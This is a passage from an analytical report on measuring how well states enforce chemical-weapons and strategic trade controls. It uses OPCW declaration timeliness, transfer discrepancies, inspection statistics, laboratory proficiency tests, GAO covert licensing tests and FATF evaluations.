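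A country can do well in the index and less well in the OPCW's classifications, or the reverse. Iceland, which the OPCW lists as having only some of the initial measures, ranks 35th of 200 in the index. The Comoros and Kiribati are in the OPCW's top group for legislation but in the index's lowest cluster. These results are compatible because the OPCW's classifications cover chemical weapons laws, while the index covers a much wider range of trade controls. An assessor therefore can't use a good result in the first as a substitute for the second. A low rank in the index also doesn't prove that a small island state is neglecting an important duty, because it may have few sensitive goods to control. For this reason, Albright and colleagues also compare countries within three tiers, based on their capacity to supply sensitive goods and their attractiveness as transshipment points.

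The team worked from public sources and did not visit the countries or send questionnaires. It interviewed experts with direct knowledge of more than 60 countries, and used some expert judgement to add or remove points. It also used the 1540 matrices, checking entries on legislation against the laws themselves and searching elsewhere when a matrix was blank. Its legal data are therefore better than a count of the Xs in the matrices, but are not independent of them.

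Enforcement is harder to score from a distance. One enforcement indicator is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which may help predict whether officials will do their work honestly but does not record what they do. Another heading is meant to measure a state's ability to prevent proliferation financing, but even there a state gains points if an international evaluation of its financial controls mentions resolution 1540. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that governments hold, and often keep secret, much of the information they wanted, including what officials know about the supply chains in their own countries.

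Governments nevertheless use the total as a mark of success. In *PH named most improved country in strategic trade control implementation*, the Philippine Department of Trade and Industry reported a rise from 482 to 755 points and from 86th to 49th place in the 2021/2022 index. Legislation carries at most 200 points in the later edition, so by those weights it can't account for the whole 273-point gain. But the total doesn't show how much of the gain came from enforcement, and some could come from changes to the indicators between editions. A donor that had helped the Philippines would need the scores under each heading and the evidence behind them. Albright and colleagues publish those scores and offer governments a full breakdown of their own results.

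The TRACER index, described in the economics series FREE Policy Briefs, takes a different approach to sanctions enforcement. It separates the weakness of a country's enforcement institutions from the country's exposure to evasion through geography and trade. This matters when an evaluator compares results, because a busy port beside a sanctioned country may handle more illegal cargo than a remote port even if its customs officers are much better at their jobs.

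Researchers have also used the Peddling Peril Index to study which factors are associated with stronger controls. *Correlating Countries’ Commitment to Non-Proliferation with their Level of Strategic Trade Control* uses the 2021/2022 scores to compare groups of countries by their need for controls, their commitment to non-proliferation and their opposition to traditional non-proliferation regimes. One group is countries planning or building their first nuclear power plant, which often overlook the need for export controls to protect the technology they acquire.

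Part of any correlation between commitment and total scores would come from measuring the same thing twice, because the index awards points for joining non-proliferation treaties and groups. Using the enforcement score alone would reduce this problem, but that score still relies on indirect indicators such as perceived corruption. To test whether the measures in a state's matrix are associated with better control in practice, researchers would need results from another source, such as the licences its officials have refused or the illegal shipments they have found.

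## Records that show whether a national authority is working

Operating records, such as dated declarations, licences and inspection reports, are produced only when an authority does its work. For chemical weapons, some evidence from these records is already public, although it covers officials' paperwork more than seizures. An authority has to prepare a new declaration every year, and the OPCW records the date it arrives.

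### Declaration dates

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 90 days after the end of each calendar year to declare that year's activities. To meet the deadline, an authority has to know which companies make or trade the relevant chemicals, obtain their figures, add them up and send the result to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the members that submitted declarations for 2024 and the date of each part.

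The deadline was 31 March 2025. By 31 March 2026, 90 states had reported declarable activities, 21 of them late. Another 11 had sent "nil" declarations, meaning they had nothing to declare.

Some of the delays mean very little. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were one day late, and Singapore was four days late. Ten of the 21 late states had declared by the end of April, and the other 11 took between five weeks and a year.

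Longer delays are more informative, partly because punctuality tends to persist. Of the 69 states that declared their 2024 activities on time, 59 also met the deadline for 2025, compared with only 7 of the 21 that had been late. The dates therefore seem to reflect lasting conditions in each state, though these could be a slow ministry or uncooperative companies as well as an unskilled authority. The number of punctual states has not improved. Including nil declarations, it was 76 for activities in 2023 (OPCW, 2025, annual report on 2024), 76 for 2024 and 72 for 2025.

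An authority can also show that it is tracking a deadline by warning that it will be late. Since 2007, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, has asked states that expect difficulties to tell the staff early, and late declarations were a separate item on its agenda in July 2025. Of the 24 states that declared activities for 2024 but missed the next deadline, only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had warned the staff.

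### Legal status and punctuality

An evaluator can compare these dates with the legal status that the OPCW gave each state in July 2025, based mainly on governments' reports about their laws. The eight states below show how much practice can differ from law.

| State | Initial measures covered by law | Date of declaration for 2024 | Days late | On time for 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | No legislation | 28 March 2025 | 0 | Yes |
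| Libya | No legislation | 31 March 2025 | 0 | No |
| El Salvador | Some | 24 February 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Kuwait | Some | 30 March 2026 | 364 | Yes |
| Azerbaijan | All | 8 July 2025 | 99 | No |
| Serbia | All | 22 July 2025 | 113 | No |
| Indonesia | All | 1 August 2025 | 123 | No |
| Turkmenistan | All | 19 November 2025 | 233 | No |

Kenya had only a draft law, but its officials sent national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals and an updated list of other chemical plants. They must have obtained the figures under other powers or with companies' cooperation. Indonesia was in the OPCW's top group for legislation when the count closed on 31 July 2025, but its declaration arrived the next day, four months late. Turkmenistan took almost eight months to send only its totals for Schedule 3 chemicals. Serbia's authority missed two deadlines in 2025, including the October deadline for declaring planned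 work at a Schedule 1 facility.

These cases show that having the law is neither necessary nor sufficient for declaring on time. But among states with something to declare, about four in five of those with full legislation were on time, compared with fewer than half of those with partial legislation. A legal power to demand figures may help an authority meet the deadline, or well-organised governments may be better at both passing laws and sending declarations. Comparing two lists of states can't separate these explanations.

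The comparison also leaves out the 92 of the OPCW's 193 members that sent no declarations for 2024. Of the 27 states with no legislation on record, only Kenya and Libya sent any. Many of the 92 probably have nothing to declare, but an authority that has never looked for relevant companies would also send nothing.

Trade figures can help show whether a national authority is working. The OPCW received declarations from 102 states for 2023, but those declarations showed 124 states trading in Schedule 3 chemicals. At least 22 states therefore appeared only in their trading partners' figures. They may have been right not to declare, since the duty begins at 30 tonnes a year for each Schedule 3 chemical. But anyone assessing one of these states could ask its authority whether it knew about the shipments.

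A declaration submitted on time can still be wrong, because an official can meet the deadline by copying last year's figures or leaving out a company that did not reply. Waiting for that company's reply may make the declaration late but more accurate. The submission date is therefore best used to check whether the office functions at all.

Declaration dates can show changes that a count of laws would miss. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW supported exchange visits in which officials from India advised Kenya's authority, Malaysia advised Sri Lanka's and the United States advised Guatemala's. Kenya and Sri Lanka declared on time for both 2024 and 2025. Guatemala, whose law covers only some of the initial measures, was 43 days late for 2024 and on time for 2025. This is encouraging, but six other states that were late for 2024 were also on time for 2025. To attribute Guatemala's improvement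 to the visit, an evaluator would need the visit's exact date and several earlier years of Guatemala's declarations.

### When two countries' trade figures disagree

A transfer discrepancy is a mismatch between what an exporting and an importing state declare about the same trade. It is a harder test than a deadline, because the authority's figures have to agree with those of another government. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains how mismatches arise and what states should do about them:

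1. Companies tell their national authority which scheduled chemicals they have imported and exported.
2. The authority adds up the year's trade in each chemical with each partner country and puts the totals in its declaration.
3. OPCW staff compare the exporter's total with the importer's. They record a discrepancy if the gap exceeds the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.
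4. The staff write to the states concerned.
5. Each authority checks its records and returns a form with the cause and, where necessary, a corrected figure.

In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporting state declares 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, but the importing state declares only 20. The exporter checks its files and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different Schedule 3 chemical. Its corrected total is 35 tonnes, which reduces the gap between the two declarations from 35 tonnes to 15. Since 15 tonnes is below the threshold, the OPCW no longer treats the gap as a discrepancy, even though nobody has explained it.

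Most of the causes of discrepancies listed in the guidance are innocent. An official may type tonnes instead of kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because some countries use a comma as a decimal point. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in the exporter's declaration for one year and the importer's for the next. Two states may also lawfully apply different rules to mixtures. The treaty's guidelines exempt many mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a scheduled chemical, but a state may set a stricter limit, such as 10 percent, and so count trade that its partner leaves out.

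Other causes have more to do with border control. A state may fail to declare at all, or officials may record a transit country as a shipment's destination. Chemicals may also enter or leave through a free-trade zone without the government's knowledge. An authority that traces a discrepancy to such a zone has found a gap in its own controls, even if the shipment was legitimate.

Discrepancies are common. In the declarations for 2023, the OPCW counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states. Of these, 807 were above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. The rate has hardly changed in recent years. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives 581 discrepancies among 817 such transfers for 2019, or 71 percent.

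The OPCW's annual report records that staff continued to follow up these discrepancies, but not how many of them states resolved. This is a serious omission for anyone evaluating assistance, because replies depend on the authority, whereas the number of discrepancies depends on both trading partners. That number could also fall without any improvement at the border if states agreed to count in the same way. A World Trade Organization (WTO) publication describes efforts to harmonise reporting for this purpose.

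Import and export figures differ in 70 percent of cases, so a discrepancy alone is very weak evidence of smuggling. It is more useful as a test of customs work. To explain why a neighbour's export figure differs from its own import figure, a government needs customs officers who identified the chemical correctly, companies that kept invoices, and an office that can find the customs records and the invoices. A statute does not guarantee any of these. The evaluator also has nothing to set up, because the trading partner supplies the second set of figures.

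Comparing two governments' declarations won't reveal a shipment that neither government knows about, because the declarations will agree. Two authorities could also make their figures match by telephone without looking at any invoices. An evaluator should therefore ask for both the explanation of a discrepancy and the documents that support it.

Declarations match much better for trade in Schedule 1 chemicals. States declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and both the sending and receiving states had notified and declared 28 of them. Matching is much easier for these chemicals because there are few shipments and governments notify the OPCW of each one separately. Even so, the result suggests the poor match for other chemicals is not inevitable.

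The OPCW's published totals do not identify the states responsible, and under its guidance officials should not name the other country in an ordinary email because the information is confidential. An evaluator would need the assisted state's permission to see that state's file. The most useful items would be the dates of the OPCW's letters and the authority's replies, the causes the authority gave, and the corrections it made. The evaluator should look closely at replies marked "not identified", which a state is meant to choose when it has checked its data and found neither an error nor an explanation. One or two such replies could reflect a partner's mistakes, but an authority that gives this answer every time may not be checking its data.

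### What OPCW inspectors find

The OPCW inspected 200 industrial facilities in 2024. It recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. At three other inspections, they found that the state had wrongly declared a plant that was not subject to inspection.

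These findings are an outside check on the national authorities' work. Recommendations at 54 percent of inspections suggest that incomplete declarations are normal, although some of the missing information may be trivial. The OPCW does not break the published figures down by country. The OPCW (2019) published an unclassified summary of its 2018 verification work, and its Executive Council had a Verification Implementation Report for 2024 on its agenda in October 2025. An evaluator working for a member government could ask whether the report for 2024 contains more detail. The assisted state may also be willing to share the findings from its own plants.

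For most countries, there will be few inspection findings to share. At the end of 2024, 80 states had 5,072 facilities subject to inspection. That year, the OPCW inspected 39 percent of the Schedule 1 facilities, 18 percent of the Schedule 2 sites, and 3 percent of both the Schedule 3 sites and the 4,441 other chemical plants. At that pace, inspecting each of the other chemical plants once would take about 32 years.

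The number of inspections a state hosts also depends on how many the OPCW carries out overall. The organisation carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 but only 80 in 2021, and it has not yet returned to the earlier level. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports a return to 241. If the total rises, some assisted states will host more inspections without doing anything differently.

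Evidence on undeclared plants is even scarcer. The OPCW's industry figures for 2024 do not count plants that states should have declared but did not. The three wrongly declared plants were the opposite error. The OPCW reports that 99.5 percent of the declarable plants outside the three schedules had an up-to-date entry for 2023, but this is a percentage of the plants it already knows about. It does not measure coverage, the share of all relevant sites that an authority has identified.

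The best-documented case of undeclared sites is Syria, where the government was hiding a weapons programme. A dedicated OPCW team began questioning Syria's first declaration in 2014. Over the next ten years, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a chemical weapons production facility, four research facilities and activities with six warfare agents. By the end of 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and considered only seven resolved. Concealing an arsenal is a different problem from a national authority overlooking a small factory, but the Syrian case shows how much work it can take to find what a declaration leaves out.

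### What a national report can add

National authorities hold information that the OPCW does not publish. In the United Kingdom, the law obliges the government to give Parliament an annual report on how it has applied the Chemical Weapons Act. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) is 12 pages long and covers most of the national authority's routine work:

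- The authority contacts about 350 organisations each year to collect information on their chemical activities.
- It hosted five OPCW inspections in 2025: three at industrial sites, one at a Schedule 1 facility and one at a store for old chemical weapons. None left an unresolved issue.
- Eleven organisations received licences for Schedule 1 chemicals, two of which were allowed to produce them.
- One shipment of a Schedule 1 chemical entered the country, and the authority notified the OPCW in time.

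An outsider can check parts of this against the OPCW's list. The department gives 18 March 2025 as the date of its declaration for 2024, and 20 August and 23 September as the dates of two declarations about planned activities. The list has the same three dates.

The department also publishes figures for every year since 1997, so evaluators can see gradual changes. The number of organisations declaring large-scale production of organic chemicals outside the schedules fell from 132 in 1997 to 66 in 2025. The decline could reflect a shrinking industry or an authority that has lost track of some companies. An evaluator could find out by comparing the declarations with tax or business registers.

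The British report is a good model of openness about administration, but it contains surprisingly little about enforcement. It does not give the number of violations, investigations, prosecutions or refused licence applications. Its inspection figures cover only OPCW inspections, so readers cannot tell how often British officials visited sites to check companies' figures.

Kenya is a useful comparison because its authority declares on time but has no dedicated law to support it. An outsider can learn from the OPCW's list when Kenya declared and which categories of data it sent, but not how many companies Kenyan officials contacted, how many replied, or whether anyone checked the answers. If the authority collected the data properly, it would have much of this information in its files and could publish it in a two-page annual summary.

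Donors could make such a summary a condition of assistance, or legal advisers could include a duty to publish one in the draft law, like the duty in the British act. The draft should also require figures for national inspections, refused licences, violations and prosecutions, which the British report leaves out. If the authority then failed to publish, that would be a warning that the office had stopped working.

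## Interpreting inspection and violation counts, and testing detection directly

The number of violations an authority reports catching each year doesn't by itself show how well it enforces the law, because that number depends partly on how many violations there were to catch. A low count can result from companies obeying the law or from inspectors missing violations. Distinguishing between the two requires measuring how often inspectors find a violation that is present, and the most direct way to do that is to plant violations and record how many they find.

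### What the number of catches depends on

On average, an authority's catches in a year are the product of three quantities:

**Expected catches = violations × share of sites inspected × detection rate**

The detection rate is the probability that an inspection finds a violation when one exists. The share inspected is the share of all relevant sites, including any unknown to the authority. If a country has 50 relevant sites and its authority inspects all 40 on its list, the share is 80 percent. The equation assumes that inspectors are no more likely to visit a violating site than any other.

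The invented cases below all have a detection rate of 50 percent.

| Situation | Violations | Share of sites inspected | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many violations, few inspections | 20 | 10% | 1 |
| Few violations, every site inspected | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| Many violations, just after inspections increase | 20 | 50% | 5 |
| The same country, once companies have noticed | 4 | 50% | 1 |

The countries in the top two rows would each report catching one violation, though 19 violations continue in one country and only one in the other.

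The bottom two rows show the effect of deterrence. Good enforcement discourages violations, so catches can rise when inspections increase and then fall as companies start to obey. If a donor pays for the extra inspections in a country that starts out as in the top row, catches go from one to five and back to one, while violations fall from 20 to 4. An evaluator who compared catches in only the first and last years would conclude that nothing had changed.

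A fall in the number of violations found is therefore good news only if the authority still inspects as many sites as before and inspects them equally well. A count of zero is the hardest to interpret, because it can mean either that sites complied or that inspectors missed violations. The absence of "uncertainties" in the OPCW's 2024 industry inspections is ambiguous in the same way.

### Forty sites and eight inspections

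When violations are rare, the number found depends heavily on chance. Suppose a country has 40 chemical sites, 3 of them in violation, and its authority inspects 8 at random and detects half of the violations at the sites it inspects. The expected number of violations found is 3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.3, and the authority has about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one.

That chance depends on how many of the three violating sites the inspectors visit. They leave 32 of the 40 sites unvisited, and the probability that all three violating sites are among those 32 is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38, or 50.2 percent. Similar calculations give the chances that they visit one, two or all three. At each violating site they visit, they have a 50 percent chance of missing the violation.

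| Violating sites visited | Probability | Chance of missing every violation there | Probability × chance of missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.20% | 100% | 50.20% |
| 1 | 40.16% | 50% | 20.08% |
| 2 | 9.07% | 25% | 2.27% |
| 3 | 0.57% | 12.5% | 0.07% |

The last column adds up to 72.62 percent, the chance that the inspectors find nothing. The chance that they find at least one violation is therefore 27.38 percent.

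An authority that carried out its plan in full would thus report no violations in almost three years out of four, even though three sites were breaking the law. If it chooses sites at random again each year and the same three keep violating, its chance of catching at least one over five years rises to about 80 percent, so it makes sense to add up several years of results before drawing conclusions.

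One year without detected violations rules out very little. Even if 24 of the 40 sites were in violation, the authority would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none of them.

The authority could improve its chance of catching a violation by inspecting more sites or by inspecting them more skilfully. Visiting 16 sites instead of 8 would raise that chance to 49 percent, while a perfect detection rate at the original 8 would raise it to 50 percent. Training that doubles the detection rate is about as valuable here as doubling the number of visits, but a count of inspections would not show the improvement.

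### Choosing sites by risk

An authority with useful information about its companies, such as tip-offs or unexplained trade figures, would be unwise to choose sites at random. Suppose officials place 10 of the 40 sites in a high-risk group, and 2 of the 3 violating sites are in that group. If they make all 8 visits there, the chance of catching at least one violation rises from 27 to 64 percent, and the expected number of catches rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

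Targeting inspections by risk improves enforcement, but it gives a misleading picture of the country. On average, inspectors would find violations at 10 percent of the 8 sites. An evaluator who treated those sites as typical and corrected for a detection rate of 50 percent would estimate that 20 percent of all sites, or 8 of the 40, had violations, when the true number is 3. With random selection, the same calculation gives the right answer on average. Targeted inspections may also produce an estimate that is too low, if officials are wrong about where the risk lies or mostly visit sites near the capital.

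Comparisons over time can also be misleading. If a donor teaches an authority to choose inspection sites by risk, the authority can detect more than twice as many violations even if companies commit the same number as before. The increase is an achievement, but it isn't evidence that companies have become less honest.

One remedy is to keep some visits random and record which ones. With 6 visits in the high-risk group and 2 among the other 30 sites, chosen at random within each group, the chance of catching a violation is still 53 percent. The evaluator can then weight each group's results by the group's size. The estimate will be rough, since a single violation caught in the 2 low-risk visits would count as 30. It becomes useful only after several years, and it still depends on knowing the detection rate.

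### Planting violations to measure detection

The examples so far assume a detection rate, but a real authority doesn't know its own rate because the violations its inspectors miss leave no record. A planted test can estimate it. A tester introduces known discrepancies or simulated violations and counts how many the authority finds. Because the tester knows the total, the share found is an estimate of the detection rate.

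A fair test also includes items with nothing wrong, because an official who reported every file as suspicious would find every planted violation but would be no use at a busy port. The tester has to decide in advance what counts as finding a violation, since noticing a problem is easier than documenting it well enough to act on.

### The OPCW's tests for laboratories

The OPCW depends on outside laboratories to analyse samples from its inspections and from investigations of alleged chemical attacks. It checks their work with proficiency tests, which began in 1996, according to *History of Organophosphorus Compounds*. It has separate testing programmes for environmental and biomedical samples (OPCW, 2025). The results described here are all from the environmental tests.

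For each test, one experienced laboratory prepares the samples and another helps mark the answers. The samples imitate environmental material and are usually water or organic liquids, sometimes solids. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* describes how the preparing laboratory adds several chemicals at between 1 and 50 parts per million, often with substances such as diesel fuel that make them harder to identify. Participants must identify the chemicals and confirm each one with at least two analytical techniques. They have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results, according to a scientist at the British defence laboratory Dstl quoted in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

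The two most recent tests each had seven planted chemicals. A laboratory gets credit for a chemical only if it reports the chemical and supplies sufficient data. The table combines the ratings for the 57th test, which ended in August 2025 (OPCW, 2025), and the 58th, which ended in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

| Rating | What the laboratory did | 57th test | 58th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identified all seven chemicals with sufficient data | 2 | 12 |
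| B | Identified six | 2 | 8 |
| C | Identified four or five | 8 | 3 |
| D | Identified three or fewer | 3 | 2 |
| F | Reported a chemical that counted as a false positive | 1 | 0 |
| F* | Missed the deadline for its report | 1 | 0 |
| Total | Regular participants | 17 | 25 |

In the 58th test, the 25 regular participants reported 170 of a possible 175 chemicals but supplied sufficient data for only 147. Their combined detection rate was therefore 97 percent if every reported chemical counts, or 84 percent if only those with sufficient data count. Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received a D because none of its data were sufficient. One reason to grade this strictly is that a government accused of a chemical attack will look for weaknesses in the evidence. For a customs officer deciding whether to hold a drum overnight, however, a correct identification with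 incomplete data might be enough.

Eleven laboratories were regular participants in both the 57th and 58th tests. Nine of them got a better rating the second time, and none got a worse one. Some of this may be due to the OPCW's rule that a laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause, and what it has done about it, before it can take another test. But the 58th test may also have been easier, because the 57th included an unusual chemical that at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that submitted reports on time did not report. An evaluator should therefore compare a laboratory with the others in the same test before concluding that it has improved.

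To receive real samples from the OPCW, a laboratory must become "designated". The conditions, set out in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), are demanding:

- The laboratory must have a recognised quality system and accreditation for this type of analysis.
- It must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests.
- Its last three ratings must be three As, or two As and a B.
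- Once designated, it must normally take a test every year. If it performs badly, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw its designation and will stop sending it samples.

With seven chemicals per test, a laboratory can fall short on only one of the 21 chemicals in three tests. If it had a 95 percent chance of success with each chemical, independently of the others, it would meet this standard about 72 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance, it would do so only about 6 percent of the time. The rule keeps out most mediocre laboratories, but it will also suspend some good ones through bad luck.

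In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 states were designated, four of them suspended. OPCW (2023) listed 26 in 21 states, one of them suspended. The number designated grew by three, but the number that could receive real samples was 25 in both years.

None of the 29 designated laboratories is in Africa, so designation would be a poor measure of most assistance there. Intermediate results are more useful. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes a preliminary competency test for laboratories starting out, and a programme that pairs them with more experienced ones. Laboratories can also take a full proficiency test without receiving a rating. Kenya's government laboratory took the 58th test this way and reported four of the seven chemicals, three with sufficient data. Tanzania's reported six but had sufficient data for none. Either result would earn a D in a regular test, but they suggest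 different training needs. Tanzania's chemists seem to need help mainly with documenting what they find, while Kenya's seem to need help with finding more chemicals as well.

A proficiency test begins when the samples arrive at the laboratory, so it can't show whether a customs officer would have stopped the lorry or taken a sample. Testing that requires an exercise in which officials believe the case is real.

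### Covert tests of radioactive materials licensing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run such exercises to test controls on radioactive materials. Hospitals and industry need these materials, but terrorists could put them in a "dirty bomb" to contaminate an area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licences for them and has passed this power to many states.

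In 2003, GAO reported weaknesses in the licensing system, and the NRC gave its staff new guidance. A Senate subcommittee then asked GAO to find out whether this had solved the problem. *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes two licence applications GAO made in the names of fictitious companies. The NRC granted one company a genuine licence, and two suppliers then agreed to sell it equipment containing radioactive material. GAO withdrew the other application after a state regulator said its staff would visit the premises.

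The NRC responded quickly, suspending licensing on 1 June 2007 and issuing stricter guidance less than two weeks later. NRC (2007) promised that every new applicant for these materials would receive a visit or have to appear in person, but it also called the risk from the materials small.

GAO tested the system again in the first half of 2015, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. This time it rented empty premises for three fictitious companies and applied to three licensing offices. Two offices refused after visiting, but an official at the third accepted the company's assurances without looking closely at the business. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) therefore counts the controls as effective in two of the three cases.

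The NRC's Duncan White (2016) wrote that staff at the third office had not completed all the required steps during the test, but staff at the other two had. The state revoked the licence, and by December 2015 all licensing and inspection staff at the NRC and in the states had been retrained. The NRC also tightened its guidance on visits in 2019. All three offices had the same required steps at the time of the test, so a reviewer who read only the rules would have rated them equally.

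The third test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), examined whether sellers would notice that a buyer's licence was false. Two sellers shipped the material, which GAO refused on delivery and had returned safely. A third order failed because of the false licence, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The three tests' results don't form a trend, because the earlier tests were mainly of licensing offices.

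The NRC responded much more slowly this time. It reminded companies of the existing rules and drafted a new one requiring sellers to check licences with the regulator. In March 2024 its commissioners split two to two on the draft rule, so it failed. By March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on the rule. It had also postponed work on security features for licences, which it now expects to finish in early 2027.

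The NRC said in a written reply that it "respectfully disagrees" with GAO and considers its present security requirements for these quantities sufficient. GAO counters that a dirty bomb using them could cause billions of dollars in economic damage. A covert test can show that a control failed, but it doesn't settle whether to pay for a better one.

GAO's follow-up also shows how a count can mislead. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the NRC implemented 100 percent of the recommendations made five years earlier, but that figure leaves out the recommendations from 2016 and 2022 that are still open. GAO found that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations on dirty-bomb risks made between 2012 and 2024.

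### How little a few tests prove

American licensing offices refused two of three applications from fictitious companies, a detection rate of about 67 percent, but so few cases are compatible with almost any true rate. A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true rates left after excluding those that would make the observed result very unlikely. The intervals below come from a standard exact method.

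| Planted violations found | Share found | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | about 9–99% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | about 35–93% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | about 69–100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | about 60–79% |

Detecting all ten violations in ten tests is good evidence that an authority finds most violations, but it doesn't show that the authority finds nearly all of them. An authority with a true detection rate of 69 percent would find all ten about 2.5 percent of the time (0.69^10 ≈ 0.025). The method excludes any lower rate as too unlikely.

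Improvements are even harder to establish. An authority might find four of ten planted violations before a training course and seven of ten afterwards. If the course had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 37 percent of the time.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Ten errors planted in one official's files on the same morning are closer to one test of that official than to ten tests of the authority. The Hungarian laboratory's seven failures in one round may also have had a single cause, such as a mistake in how it presented its data.

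An uncertain detection rate also makes the number of violations uncertain. Suppose an authority inspects 20 percent of its sites at random and catches one violation, and its inspectors found seven of ten planted violations in a test. Rearranging the equation gives 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7), or about seven violations in the country. Using the ends of the interval for the detection rate gives about 5 or 14. This range is too narrow, because it doesn't account for chance in how many violations the inspections caught.

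The obvious solution is to run more tests, including small ones. An evaluator could plant errors in dozens of company reports for much less money than staging one false shipment. The evaluator can also combine results from several years if the tests were similar and the authority did not change much in between. The same limits would apply to planted tests of AI verification.

### Consent, notice, cost and training to the test

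GAO could test the NRC without warning because it works for Congress. A foreign donor has no such authority, and a staged shipment or false declaration could break the assisted state's laws. The OPCW avoids this problem by making its proficiency tests voluntary. OPCW (2025), the call for nominations for the 58th test, includes a form that the national authority must sign and stamp. But voluntary tests may attract the more confident laboratories, so the results may not represent all laboratories.

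The donor could obtain consent for a covert test when it negotiates the assistance. A minister or the state's audit office would approve the general plan, but the officials being tested would not know the details. The agreement should prohibit dangerous material, specify who can stop the exercise, and protect officials from punishment for failing. It should also require the evaluator to report any refusals and withdrawals along with the scores.

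Advance notice is a problem even when everyone has agreed to take part. The OPCW publishes a tentative timetable for its tests up to two years ahead, and it announced the October 2025 dispatch date for the 58th test in July. A laboratory therefore has time to service its instruments and keep its best chemists free. The Dstl scientist described working weekends and long hours during a test. The results show what a laboratory can do at its best, which is more relevant to a major investigation than to routine work.

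The remedy is to agree on a period of perhaps a year without revealing the test date, and to mix the planted items with normal work. The items also need to look real. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's older *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* noted that test samples then came labelled as sample or blank. Real samples would arrive in three unidentified containers holding the sample, a control and a blank.

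Realistic tests take time and money. Dstl spent months preparing the samples for the OPCW's 56th test, and GAO began its last covert test in 2020, two years before publishing the results. The OPCW spreads the work among experienced laboratories, which can receive an A for preparing samples or helping with marking. Several donors could similarly share one set of test files across countries. They could reserve expensive field exercises for the most important controls, such as the checks at a major port.

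Officials may also learn to pass the test without getting better at their jobs. The OPCW's *Call for Applications for an Online Proficiency Testing Course* (2026) invited chemists to two weeks of training on the tests. Of the 376 chemicals planted in the first 55 tests, 191 were organophosphates, the family that includes sarin and other nerve agents, so a laboratory could reasonably concentrate on these when preparing. That is mostly harmless, because recognising nerve agents is a useful skill.

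The danger is greater for customs officers or licensing staff, who might learn to spot only one trainer's favourite trick. The tester should change the type of violation each time, keep the details secret, and include some violations that the training did not cover, because these can reveal a lot. In the 57th test, Australia's and Türkiye's laboratories identified the unusual chemical along with everything else, while most of the others did not report it.

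## Rating laws and results separately

Some international bodies rate a state's laws separately from how its authorities apply them. Rating practice takes visits and expert time, so it is worth doing only if the results differ from what an assessor would expect from reading the laws.

Ratings of this kind cover most of the world in money-laundering controls and aviation safety. In health security, many governments have rated themselves and then had outsiders rate them on the same subjects. Researchers have compared such ratings with what happened in the COVID-19 pandemic.

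### How FATF assesses a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its members are mostly large economies. Nine regional bodies use the same method to assess the other countries and territories that have accepted the standards, which brings the total to about 200.

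Each evaluation in FATF's fourth round, which began in 2013, produced 51 ratings. Forty were for technical compliance, one for each FATF recommendation, and showed whether the country had the required laws, regulations and institutions. The other 11 were for effectiveness in achieving "immediate outcomes", such as prosecuting people who finance terrorism. Each type of rating had a four-level scale.

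| Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: outcome achieved to a very large extent |
| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: achieved to a large extent |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: achieved to some extent |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: not achieved, or hardly at all |

FATF treats the top two levels on each scale as satisfactory.

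The assessors are experts from other governments. They read the laws and the written evidence, then usually spend about two weeks in the country, mostly in meetings. For the outcome on money laundering, they would want the numbers of investigations, prosecutions and convictions, and would go through individual cases with the officials who handled them. FATF tells governments that sound laws are important, but that using them and getting results is even more important.

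Under the method FATF (2013) adopted for that round, a country had to show that its system was effective, given the risks it faced, so missing evidence counted against it. The OPCW, by contrast, generally keeps a state's previous classification if the state doesn't reply.

Assessors also interview banks and other businesses that must follow the rules, to check what officials claim. A regulator may say it has issued guidance that companies have never read. FATF (2022) examined 59 evaluations to see how well businesses understood their duties under UN sanctions on weapons proliferation. Banks and other financial institutions had at least a medium understanding in more than two-thirds of the countries. But in 70 percent of countries, lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses had a poor or unclear understanding.

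### The gap between FATF's ratings

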